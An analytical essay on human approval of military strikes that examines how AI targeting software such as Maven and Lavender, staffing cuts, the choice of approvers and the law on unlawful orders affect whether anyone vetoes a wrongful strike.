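At a headquarters in Kandahar, a military lawyer also advised against a strike, because he saw no hostile act or intent in the video. The commander there had just taken a call from a colonel who he believed wanted the vehicles destroyed, but he still chose to have them stopped and searched. The captain did not know about this plan and approved the strike on his own authority.

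Rank explains only part of the failure. The lead screener said it was not her job to second-guess commanders, which suggests a steep authority gradient. But she had also contradicted the crew twice in writing about the vehicles' route, and the commander in Kandahar had resisted a superior. Neither objection reached the captain. If three people in a row each relay an unwelcome report four times out of five, it arrives only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Training the screener to be more assertive would have helped only if she could persuade the crew she was contradicting, or bypass them.

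The captain might have approved the strike even with better reports, because intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering. But the helicopter crews stopped shooting when they saw brightly coloured clothes that suggested women and children, so an earlier warning could well have made them hesitate.

The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. It also criticised the command posts. General Stanley McChrystal, who led the allied forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. The investigator found no fault with the screeners.

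A drone strike that killed two Americans in Helmand province showed the same weakness. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that an analyst in Indiana had noticed that the people on screen were shooting away from the Marines they were supposedly attacking.

### Permission to speak in Somalia

Analysts sometimes settle a disagreement among themselves and report only their conclusion. On 1 April 2018, an American strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child along with four men whom the military considered militants. The military's partly redacted review, published by The Intercept as *Attachment 3-2* (2023), found that analysts had disagreed about how many people were in the vehicle. They agreed on a number and reported that everyone was an adult man, without mentioning the disagreement.

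The investigator mainly blamed a lack of time. Later reviewers could watch the video repeatedly, but the original team was under "perceived pressure" to deliver its assessment quickly. Some of its members had little or no experience with video. The investigator recommended that senior analysts tell their teams before each shift that accuracy matters more than speed. According to the review's summary, staff must also report any discrepancy, however far the strike has progressed, and everyone in the operations centre is "empowered to speak up at any point".

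The duty to report every discrepancy is more useful than permission to speak, because an analyst can cite the rule instead of having to decide whether a doubt is worth annoying a superior for. Neither instruction requires the strike to wait until someone resolves the doubt.

Speaking up might not have saved the woman and child. The analysts had disagreed about the number of passengers, not their sex or age, and several reviews after the strike also failed to find any women or children. Only analysts with decades of combined experience spotted them. But a commander who knew about the disagreement would have had a reason to ask for another look.

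### When the commander backs the machine

An analyst who rejects a program's nomination may seem to be obstructing the commander who chose the program, set its confidence threshold and determined the pace of work. That pressure can make software hard to contradict even though, unlike a captain, it cannot take offence or punish anyone. The Israeli officers who worked with Lavender faced this pressure when their superiors shouted for more targets.

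Speed makes each objection more visible. The US Army's hopes for Maven imply 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, a doubt that takes ten minutes to settle takes as long as about eight other decisions. An analyst who raises three doubts in a shift may cause the team to miss its target number of decisions, even if all three doubts are sound.

Like the KLM captain's prestige, a machine's good record can also lead an analyst who sees a problem to assume that the mistake is their own. A smaller staff also leaves fewer colleagues who might object first. In the Milgram experiment where two colleagues did so, only 10% of participants went to the maximum voltage.

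Software could instead help a junior analyst. If a program in Uruzgan had labelled one of the figures a probable child, the screener would have had support that the crew could not dismiss as one contractor's opinion, but if it had labelled the figure an adult man, she would have had to dispute the program's label as well as the crew's judgment. The automation-bias experiments had no commander demanding speed, and the medical trials had no machine, so neither measures the combined effect of the two pressures.

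### Whether discipline needs deference

Many officers would object that armed forces depend on deference, because a unit that debates its orders under fire will get people killed. Juniors also see only part of the picture. The captain in Uruzgan had reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack. The drone's video did not show them leaving.

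This is a good argument when a crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile. It is much weaker when there is time to check. The convoy in Uruzgan was about 15 kilometres from the captain's troops when the helicopters struck, further away than when the drone first found it. Let p be the chance that an objection is right, L the harm of a wrongful strike and D the cost of waiting to check. If checking would settle the matter, a pause is worthwhile when

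p × L > D

Suppose a junior analyst's objections are right only one time in ten, but a wrongful strike is 50 times as bad as a ten-minute delay. Pausing ten minutes for each objection then prevents, on average, five times as much harm as it causes. If the delay would let an attacker reach the troops, however, pausing could cause more harm than it prevents.

Challenging a decision is different from disobeying it. CRM leaves the aircraft's captain in command, and the US Air Force and Navy teach it to their aircrews. The deputy of the colonel who telephoned Kandahar challenged him without breaking the chain of command. He told the colonel in person that the captain was right to wait, and the colonel swore at him and left the room.

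These techniques work better for catching errors than for refusing on principle. The KLM captain wanted a clear runway as much as his engineer did, so a convincing warning would have given him a reason to stop. A commander who has already decided to accept 15 civilian deaths learns nothing from an analyst who reports that 15 civilians are in the building. That analyst needs the authority to stop the strike, or legal protection for refusing to take part in it.

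## Who is chosen to approve

A government can require human approval for every strike and still weaken the veto by staffing its targeting cells with approvers who are unlikely to use it. Targeting software makes this easier because the government has fewer positions to fill.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco reports that with Maven, XVIII Airborne Corps needed only about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. The comparison is about efficiency, so it doesn't show that 20 people would stop as many bad strikes as 2,000.

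A small cell is much easier to screen. Suppose one officer in 20 would refuse a particular unlawful order, and interviews identify and exclude four out of five of them before they join. Only about one in 100 of the officers who join would then refuse.

| | Cell of 20 | Staff of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely objectors without screening | 1 | 100 |
| Likely objectors after screening | 0.2 | About 21 |
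| Chance of no objectors after screening | 81% | Almost zero |
| Interview time at five hours each | About 100 hours | About 10,000 hours |

A supervisor can also read every decision that 20 people make, and a government that dismissed them all would need only 20 qualified replacements.

Commanders still have a good case for the small cell. Without Maven, staff do much of the work by hand, which Probasco describes as inefficient and error-prone. Soldiers in the corps learned the software well enough to switch off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour also counts targets the cell dismisses, at least on paper. West Point cadets' resistance to bad advice suggests that the choice of people matters. A commander filling 20 posts can pick the best people and train them together, but could just as easily pick people who never object.

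More units may soon work this way. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (April 2026) noted that the Pentagon had decided to make Maven a formal programme of record, a status that usually brings long-term funding.

### Training, rank and careers

Training can teach approvers to doubt. In 2023 the Army reopened a school for red teams, which argue against a plan or look for another explanation of the evidence. The Pentagon wanted these teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. The Army later stopped paying for the instructors, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), and the Joint Staff blamed a shortage of money. The Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own course on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals, so a command that wants this training can provide it.

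A government can also change the rank of the person who approves. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Her account draws on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. A junior approver may be closer to events and have fewer strikes to consider, but also has more superiors to please and may know less about the wider operation. In Uruzgan, the captain approved a strike on vehicles that a more senior headquarters had decided to stop and search.

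A fixed term gives senior officers some independence if they can expect to finish it. Rutledge reported for ProPublica that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chose to retire nearly a year early in 2026, citing personal reasons. Several other senior officers had left early, including General Chris Donahue, who had supported Maven at XVIII Airborne Corps. Rutledge's report doesn't show that any of them left because of a refused strike. But Kori Schake, a defence scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told Rutledge that unexplained departures make the remaining officers hesitant to take initiative.

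Promotion rules influence approvers less visibly. Probasco recommends rewarding officers who combine operational, technical and purchasing skills, because such people made Maven work. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for a career track for specialists in that field, but the Pentagon had not finished creating it by the plan's 2025 deadline. An ambitious officer could therefore see a clearer career path in speeding up targeting than in checking targets. General Erik Kurilla, who championed Maven at the corps, judged its developers by the efficiency of targeting. That is sensible for software developers, but if commanders judged approvers the same way, every refusal that took time to investigate would count against the approver.

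Contractors don't usually hold the veto, but they affect what approvers see. Palantir engineers worked beside the corps's soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad, where they taught people to use Maven and collected complaints. This helped the developers fix problems quickly, such as when changes in the weather made an algorithm less accurate. Palantir also has a commercial interest in heavy use of the software. Maven's main contractor could add and drop other companies at short notice, which suits experimental software. Contractors who can be dropped that easily have less protection than soldiers or civil servants when they raise unwelcome doubts.

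### Engineers and linguists in Unit 8200

Reviewers also need the knowledge to recognise a mistake. One of Dwoskin's sources said that by October 2023, 60% of the staff of Israel's Unit 8200 worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. Three people told her that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and other intelligence leaders had cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.

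The three people's account of cuts is more important evidence that the unit lost linguists than the percentages are. The share of staff outside engineering and technology fell from 70% to 40%, but the number of such staff would have stayed the same if the unit had grown by 75%.

Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the unit's software could not tell a coded conversation from one about fruit. An Arabic speaker might recognise the difference in seconds, but an engineer who doesn't know the language would have to accept the software's reading or find someone who does. An internal audit also found that some of the Arabic systems misunderstood slang.

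The reorganisation may also have made it harder to raise doubts. Junior analysts had been able to bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology eroded this "culture of warning". They said, for example, that an experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Her warning was about an attack on Israel, but an analyst with doubts about a target would need the same access.

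The IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Their replies did not cover the loss of linguists or of access to commanders. Sariel declined to comment. In a book he wrote before taking command, he predicted that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

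The volume of intercepted messages sometimes overwhelmed the analysts, so engineers had a real problem to solve. Former commanders who blame AI for the failure to foresee the attack of 7 October may also want to deflect attention from their own decisions. But Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* reports that the unit has since tried to recruit more Arabic-speaking analysts, including some to evaluate its AI systems, which suggests its leaders now see the shortage as a problem too.

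### America's military lawyers

American military lawyers can't forbid a strike, but a commander who ignores their advice takes a legal risk. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and Air Force. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) says he also fired the Navy's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* is more precise, reporting that the Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks earlier.

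These three officers, the judge advocates general, led the corps that supply commanders with lawyers, and they advised the civilian and military heads of their services. They did not approve individual strikes. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials from interfering with the officers' independent advice. In a letter published by Senator Hirono's office, senators argued that the dismissals appeared to violate this law.

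Hegseth said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". The AP reports that he also considered the lawyers poorly suited to making recommendations when lawful orders are given. According to ABC17 News, the office of the Army's top lawyer, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, had tried to discuss the legal basis of mass dismissals before he was himself dismissed. A right-wing social media account had also accused him of defying Hegseth's policies on diversity, but the Army denied the accusation.

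An elected government is entitled to officers who carry out its lawful orders, and a lawyer should not obstruct those orders, but part of a lawyer's job is to say which orders are lawful. A lawyer who has seen a superior dismissed as a roadblock has a reason to call a doubtful order lawful. No public evidence shows that any lawyer has changed advice on a strike for this reason, though such a change would be hard to detect. Lawyers' ability to check orders was also limited before 2025. *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer, 2025) argues that institutional obstacles already kept lawyers in tactical units from preventing misuse of the military.

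In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a review of the military's legal offices. He said they had become bloated and that uniformed lawyers should advise commanders in the fight rather than do civilian lawyers' work. Aaron Brynildson, a former military lawyer, told Defense One that he partly agreed and hoped the review would place lawyers closer to commanders. Having lawyers closer could give approvers quicker advice. A defence legal insider feared that the review would move decisions to the services' general counsels, who are political appointees.

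Other assignments have taken lawyers away from commanders. The administration had approved sending more than 600 of them to serve temporarily as immigration judges, and dozens more worked as federal prosecutors. A Senate measure would require an investigation of these assignments (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*). The number of uniformed lawyers in the Air Force and Navy rose slightly, to about 2,270, but those totals don't show the change of leadership or that some lawyers were working elsewhere.

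### The civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists gave approvers information that could justify a veto, though they had no veto themselves. They helped plan strikes, checked that targets were military and worked on no-strike lists, according to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). They also suggested smaller weapons where many civilians lived nearby.

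Most of these people are gone. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The team at Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, shrank from ten people to one. At a minute per target, one person would have needed nearly 17 hours to look at the 1,000 targets struck on the first day, when a missile hit the school in Minab. More help may have been available, because NPR's source said commands had paid for other analysts from their own budgets.

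The inspector general describes how the cuts went ahead while the rules stayed in place. In February 2025 two officials proposed closing or greatly reducing the centre, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. By April 2026 Hegseth had announced no decision, and the law and the policy on civilian harm remained in force. But many specialists had left or moved to other jobs, the Army had stopped funding a shared database, and the committee in charge no longer met. One official said their command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

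Defence officials told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the cuts were part of a shift towards "lethality". In *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one Army official called the reorganisation streamlining and another called it "strategic sidelining". Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the centre still had full-time staff and therefore complied with the law. The inspector general replied that the law also gives the centre specific tasks, and that Colby had not explained how it would perform them.

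Even before the cuts, the programme's hiring was slow, the committee gave poor guidance, and the database proved unusable in tests. Still, senior commanders urged Hegseth not to dismantle it, including Kurilla, who by then led Central Command, according to Raw Story's *‘Bombs away!’ Hegseth axed program that kept troops from killing civilians* (2026), which summarises a ProPublica investigation. Kurilla had also championed Maven, so he evidently thought fast targeting and civilian-harm specialists could work together. The investigation itself, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026), says the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

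Software might replace some of the lost work. The centre developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. A defence official praised a tool within Maven for giving civilians a better layer of protection. But the 97% figure doesn't measure accuracy, and somebody still has to bring the assessment to the commander. Another defence official told The Intercept that the centre had been "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes in Yemen.

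### Choosing enforcers for loyalty

Rulers who fear their own armed forces often choose officers for loyalty, which political scientists call coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on family, ethnic and religious ties and built parallel forces to balance the regular army. Theodore McLauchlin argued in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) that favouring one group binds it to the ruler but gives other soldiers a reason to defect during a revolt. A large army usually needs those other soldiers, but a ruler could fill a 20-person approval cell entirely from the favoured group.

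Choosing people from outside the affected community can also make force less accurate. Sheena Greitens's *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) compared Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines and found that fragmented and socially exclusive security forces tended to use more violence, partly because they had poorer information about the population.

Jason Lyall's 2010 study of the war in Chechnya, *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared village sweeps by Russian soldiers with similar sweeps by pro-Russian Chechens. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. Lyall tentatively suggests that the Chechens' local ties helped them identify insurgents and also made their threats against civilians more credible. Approvers from the affected community may therefore catch more mistakes without being any more likely to refuse a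 wrongful order.

These studies mostly concern people who used force themselves, so they are indirect evidence about approvers at a screen. They do suggest that the risk of fighting badly has restrained rulers from choosing people for loyalty. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge found that Iraq's army fought badly against Iran while Saddam Hussein put political loyalty ahead of competence, and that some units improved after he relaxed these practices. Targeting software could reduce this risk, because it does much of the skilled work whether or not the approvers are competent. A ruler with such software could choose approvers for loyalty and still hit most of the intended targets, though the approvers might miss many of the machine's mistakes.

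## The legal duty to refuse and its protection

An approver picked for loyalty still has a legal duty to refuse some orders. Courts have convicted soldiers for obeying manifestly unlawful orders, meaning orders that would be obviously illegal to an ordinary person in the soldier's position. The best-known convictions followed massacres in which the killers could see that their victims were unarmed. An approver working through a list of nominated targets rarely has such clear evidence, and the law gives little protection to someone who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful.

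### When obedience is no defence

Under the charter of the tribunal that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, having followed orders could at most reduce a defendant's sentence. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV, which holds people responsible for crimes they commit on orders, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible". Under later texts, responsibility also depends on how obvious the crime was.

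| Source | When someone who obeyed an unlawful order is still guilty |
|---|---|
| Nuremberg Principle IV (1950) | A moral choice was possible |
| Kafr Qasim judgment, Israel (1958) | The order was manifestly unlawful |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, Article 33 (1998) | The person had no legal duty to obey, knew the order was unlawful, or received a manifestly unlawful order |
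| US Manual for Courts-Martial, Rule 916(d) | The person knew the order was unlawful, or someone "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known |

Under the Rome Statute, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, but orders to commit war crimes are not necessarily so. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the statute.

The Israeli case arose on 29 October 1956, the first day of the Suez war. Border police had orders to shoot anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages. Officers told the head of Kafr Qasim about the curfew only half an hour before it began, when many villagers were away at work. As they came home, the police killed nearly 50 of them, including women and children. Officers near other villages had the same orders, but most let latecomers go home.

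A military court convicted eight of the men. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it as a warning. His definition excluded orders whose illegality only a legal expert would notice. The longest sentence was 17 years, but all eight men were free by 1960. Another court gave the brigade commander a token fine.

The My Lai massacre led to a similar ruling in the United States. On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone, which the captain denied. The military judge told the jury that such an order would not excuse Calley if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. In 1971 the jury convicted him of murdering at least 22 people. His lawyers argued on appeal for a test based on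 the least intelligent soldiers, but the court held that even they would know not to kill infants and unresisting captives. Calley was the only soldier the Army convicted over the massacre, and he spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly under house arrest.

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air. He landed between the American soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked while he arranged a rescue. His report helped bring about a ceasefire. Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, so he was intervening rather than refusing. He could see the victims, and he had a crew, a radio and an armed aircraft. An influential congressman wanted him punished, and the Army did not give him a medal for heroism until 30 years later.

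Nobody at Kafr Qasim or My Lai needed help identifying the victims, so these cases are about principled refusal. An order can sometimes be clearly illegal even to someone far away. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order, and someone watching survivors in the water on live video could recognise its illegality as easily as a sailor nearby.

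### Applying the test to a nomination

Software can't give orders, so an approver who rejects a target it nominates isn't disobeying one. Approving the nomination often means giving the order to attack, which makes it hard for the approver to claim to have been following orders. In the My Lai case, the approver's counterpart would be the captain, who by Calley's account gave the order.

A commander's order may still lie behind the software's nomination. If a commander tells staff to accept every name above a certain score, or to allow up to 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant, an approver who refuses is disobeying an order. The law on unlawful orders then applies to the commander's instruction, not to the software's output.

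When the machine nominates an illegal target by mistake, the target rarely looks illegal. An ordinary person who sees "naval facility" and a set of coordinates has no reason to think the building is a school. The manifest-illegality test therefore protects the approver from conviction for an honest mistake, but it also creates no duty to refuse in such cases. The test is much better suited to supporting refusal on principle than to catching errors.

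Even a principled objection may not meet the test. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it sets no number. Almost anyone would probably consider an order to kill 200 civilians to reach one junior militant criminal. If the number were 15 civilians, military lawyers would disagree about whether the order was lawful, so a court might well find that its illegality was not obvious.

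Knowledge of past errors may change the approver's legal position. If a commander tells an approver that one name in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 independent approvals were all right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The approver can then be almost certain of having approved an attack on at least one wrong person, without knowing which approval was the mistake.

Courts usually examine particular attacks, though, and no treaty specifies how much doubt makes an attack unlawful. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. Britain has declared that it applies this rule only to substantial doubt, which might not include a 10% chance of error.

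The case for illegality is stronger when the errors have a known cause that staff could check. If commanders knew that most wrong names came from phones passed to relatives, but ordered staff not to check who was holding the phone, they would show indifference to whether the people they killed were civilians. The order could then be manifestly unlawful even if every nomination looked normal. No court seems to have tested this argument on a targeting system.

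### The duty to verify a target

Approvers also have a duty to check targets even when nothing looks wrong. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides to launch an attack must take every feasible step to check that the target is not civilian. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding on every state.

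What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. An approver may have only twenty seconds, but commanders who chose that pace can't fairly use it to explain why nobody could check. The duty applies to commanders too, because they also plan or decide on attacks.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that failing to verify the target of the Minab school strike breached Article 57, whether or not anyone meant to hit a school. The building was a fixed target, and its conversion into a school was visible in unclassified satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated label, but targeting officers, lawyers and the approving commander shared the duty to check it. The article adds that a lawyer reviewing the same outdated file would not have found the mistake.

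The duty to refuse continues after approval. According to Just Security, three missiles hit the compound in succession, so investigators need to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes. If staff had programmed all three in advance, no human would have checked the target between the first explosion and the last.

Natali Gbele goes further in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), arguing that commanders who use decision-support software must check the software's reliability as well as the target, and that putting a person at the end of the process is not enough. In Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo says that such platforms let planners choose their data sources and flag old data. She thinks that if planners used one at Minab, failing to set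 it up to do this would itself have breached the duty.

These lawyers would place much of the responsibility on the people who build and configure the process. That seems right, because an approver can't test a targeting system in the minute before a strike.

Whether anyone committed a crime is more disputed. According to Just Security, a war crimes conviction was unlikely on the facts known at the time, because the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Bo replies that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She says the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that those responsible had not at least accepted the risk.

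Their disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The United Nations mission that investigated Minab also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Reported warnings that the target list was out of date strengthen the case against any commander who received them, but the warnings were about the whole list, not the school in particular.

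According to Just Security, a more likely charge is dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law. It requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. The maximum sentence for negligent dereliction that causes death is 18 months. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer carries up to five years, or death in time of war. An approver therefore faces a longer maximum sentence for wrongly refusing a direct order to approve than for carelessly approving a strike that kills children.

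### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this human operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve was shut while it was leaking coolant. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

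In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, so the company relied on Vasquez to intervene. She deserved some of the blame because she had been looking at her phone instead of the road, but she was working in a system that was likely to make her negligent.

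An approver fits Elish's description when the rules hold them responsible for every strike but someone else controls the data, the pace and the software. Saying that a human always makes the final decision also assigns the blame to that person.

Armed forces do not consistently scapegoat operators, though. Investigators found no negligence by the crews that shot down Flight 655 and the Tornado, although an Army board recommended a reprimand after the second Patriot loss. Whether armed forces blame the operator or nobody, the people who designed the process have little reason to improve it.

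Fear of blame could make approvers more careful, but it could also make them defer to the software. If an inquiry treats reliance on approved software as reasonable, an approver who follows a wrong nomination has a good excuse, while one who rejects a nomination that turns out to be right can cite only their own judgement.

### What happens to someone who refuses

American military law presumes that orders are lawful. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, a soldier who disobeys an order to perform a military duty does so "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

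| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | An offence, with up to five years in prison for wilfully disobeying a superior officer |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | The soldier has a defence unless they knew | No offence, if a court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | No defence | No offence, because the soldier had a duty to refuse |

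When it is unclear whether an order is lawful, the law favours obedience. A soldier who thinks there is a 70% chance that a military judge would find the order unlawful still faces a 30% risk of conviction for refusing, because a sincere mistake about the law is generally no defence. Obeying carries almost no legal risk, because the soldier only suspects that the order is unlawful and does not know it.

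Captain Howard Levy, an Army doctor, tested this during the Vietnam War. He refused to train special forces medics, partly because he believed the special forces were committing war crimes. The court let him present evidence of those crimes, then ruled that it did not establish a defence. It sentenced him to three years in prison for disobedience and for urging soldiers not to fight. Levy's claim was about what other people might do with the training. An approver who objects to a whole campaign would have a similar problem, although approving a strike is linked much more directly to a death than training a medic is.

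An approver who rejects a nomination within their own authority commits no offence, but their superiors can still punish them without a court-martial by replacing them, writing a poor evaluation or giving the decision to somebody else. For comparison, *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push* (Goodman, 2025) reports that the government fired an Army Reserve lawyer serving as an immigration judge after he granted asylum at a high rate.

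Soldiers who doubt an order can ask their commander to clarify it, or can consult a military lawyer. They can also complain to an inspector general or to Congress, and the Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals for doing so. But the act protects people who report wrongdoing, which is different from refusing to take part in it. A complaint also does not suspend a strike, and an investigation can take months.

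Civilian federal employees have somewhat better protection. Federal law forbids agencies from punishing most of them for refusing an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation. The employee still has to be right about the law. This protection could cover an official reviewing deportation cases but not a soldier approving air strikes.

### The dispute over the 2025 video

In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies told troops in a video that they could, and must, refuse illegal orders. This fairly summarized the law on manifestly unlawful orders, but they gave no examples, and critics thought the video made a risky decision sound simple. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the legislators.

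In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth separately censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and began proceedings to reduce his rank and military pension. In the censure letter, Hegseth also threatened possible prosecution if Kelly continued making such statements, according to the Free Speech Center's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). He objected to the video and to Kelly's criticism of strikes on alleged drug boats, including a second strike on two survivors of the first.

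Hegseth accused Kelly of calling lawful operations illegal and of urging troops to refuse lawful orders. He did not argue that troops must obey illegal orders. Almost everyone accepts the general rule that troops must refuse illegal orders, so the dispute is about which orders are illegal.

Kelly sued, and Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment on 12 February, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's attempt to punish Kelly over video* (2026). Hegseth had relied on the limited free-speech rights of service members. Leon said no court had ever applied those limits to military retirees, Law & Crime reports. The government appealed on 24 February, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026).

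An appeal court heard the case on 7 May. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the judges leaned towards Kelly, and Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) expected a split decision. Law360's case history lists no ruling since the hearing, so Leon's injunction appears to remain in force. Murray's *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on* (2026) reports that in November the House of Representatives shelved an attempt to impeach Hegseth over allegations that included retaliation against Kelly.

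A final victory for Kelly would give a serving approver little protection. Leon said Hegseth might have had an argument for punishing an active-duty officer, according to The Washington Times (2026). The case also concerns speech, not refusal of an order.

*Air Force major restricted to DC base, under investigation after uniformed protest* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force confined Major Jason Watson to a base while it investigated him for calling for Trump's impeachment in uniform. *Air Force major who called for Trump's impeachment requests special court-martial*, also by Stassis, reports that by September his lawyers were asking for a special court-martial, which can impose only limited punishments. Watson had not refused an order, and armed forces have long restricted political protest in uniform. But an officer deciding whether to object to a strike may not distinguish between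 political protest and refusing an order.

### Whether troops know the duty and would act on it

Most American troops seem to know that they should refuse some orders. In a survey of 818 active-duty service members by UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab, 80% understood this duty (UMass Amherst, 2025). Just over 40% named specific orders they would feel compelled to disobey, according to the researchers' article in Asia Times (2025). The most common answer, from 26% of those surveyed, was an order to harm civilians.

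An approver can know the rule and still find it hard to apply. "Harming civilians" describes My Lai well, but an approver's screen normally labels the target as a militant or a military building. Some lawful strikes also kill civilians, so even a correct estimate of civilian deaths doesn't show whether the approver must refuse.

Troops also disagreed about which law to apply. Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law* reports that more respondents cited international law than American law as their standard, and that some implied the United States might legalise acts that international law forbids. A soldier who reasons this way might recognise a war crime but expect an American court to punish them for refusing to take part.

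The survey does not show how many would actually refuse. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls that "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Hofling's hospital experiment is a reason for caution, since most nurses predicted they would refuse the telephoned order, but almost all who received it set out to obey. Most of Milgram's volunteers also obeyed, though they had far less to lose by refusing than a soldier does.

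### Whether a wider right to refuse would damage command

The best-known American argument against wider rights of refusal comes from the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Parker v. Levy*. The decision stressed the "fundamental necessity for obedience" in the armed forces, and Reason (2026) reports that the government relied on it against Kelly. Soldiers often know only part of the situation, and an elected government needs them to carry out its lawful orders.

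The argument is strong for orders in general, because most are lawful. Suppose ten of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and soldiers recognise nine of the ten but mistakenly refuse 1% of the lawful ones. They would correctly refuse nine orders and wrongly refuse about 100. More than 90% of their refusals would be wrong even though they had good judgement, so it makes sense to presume that an order is lawful.

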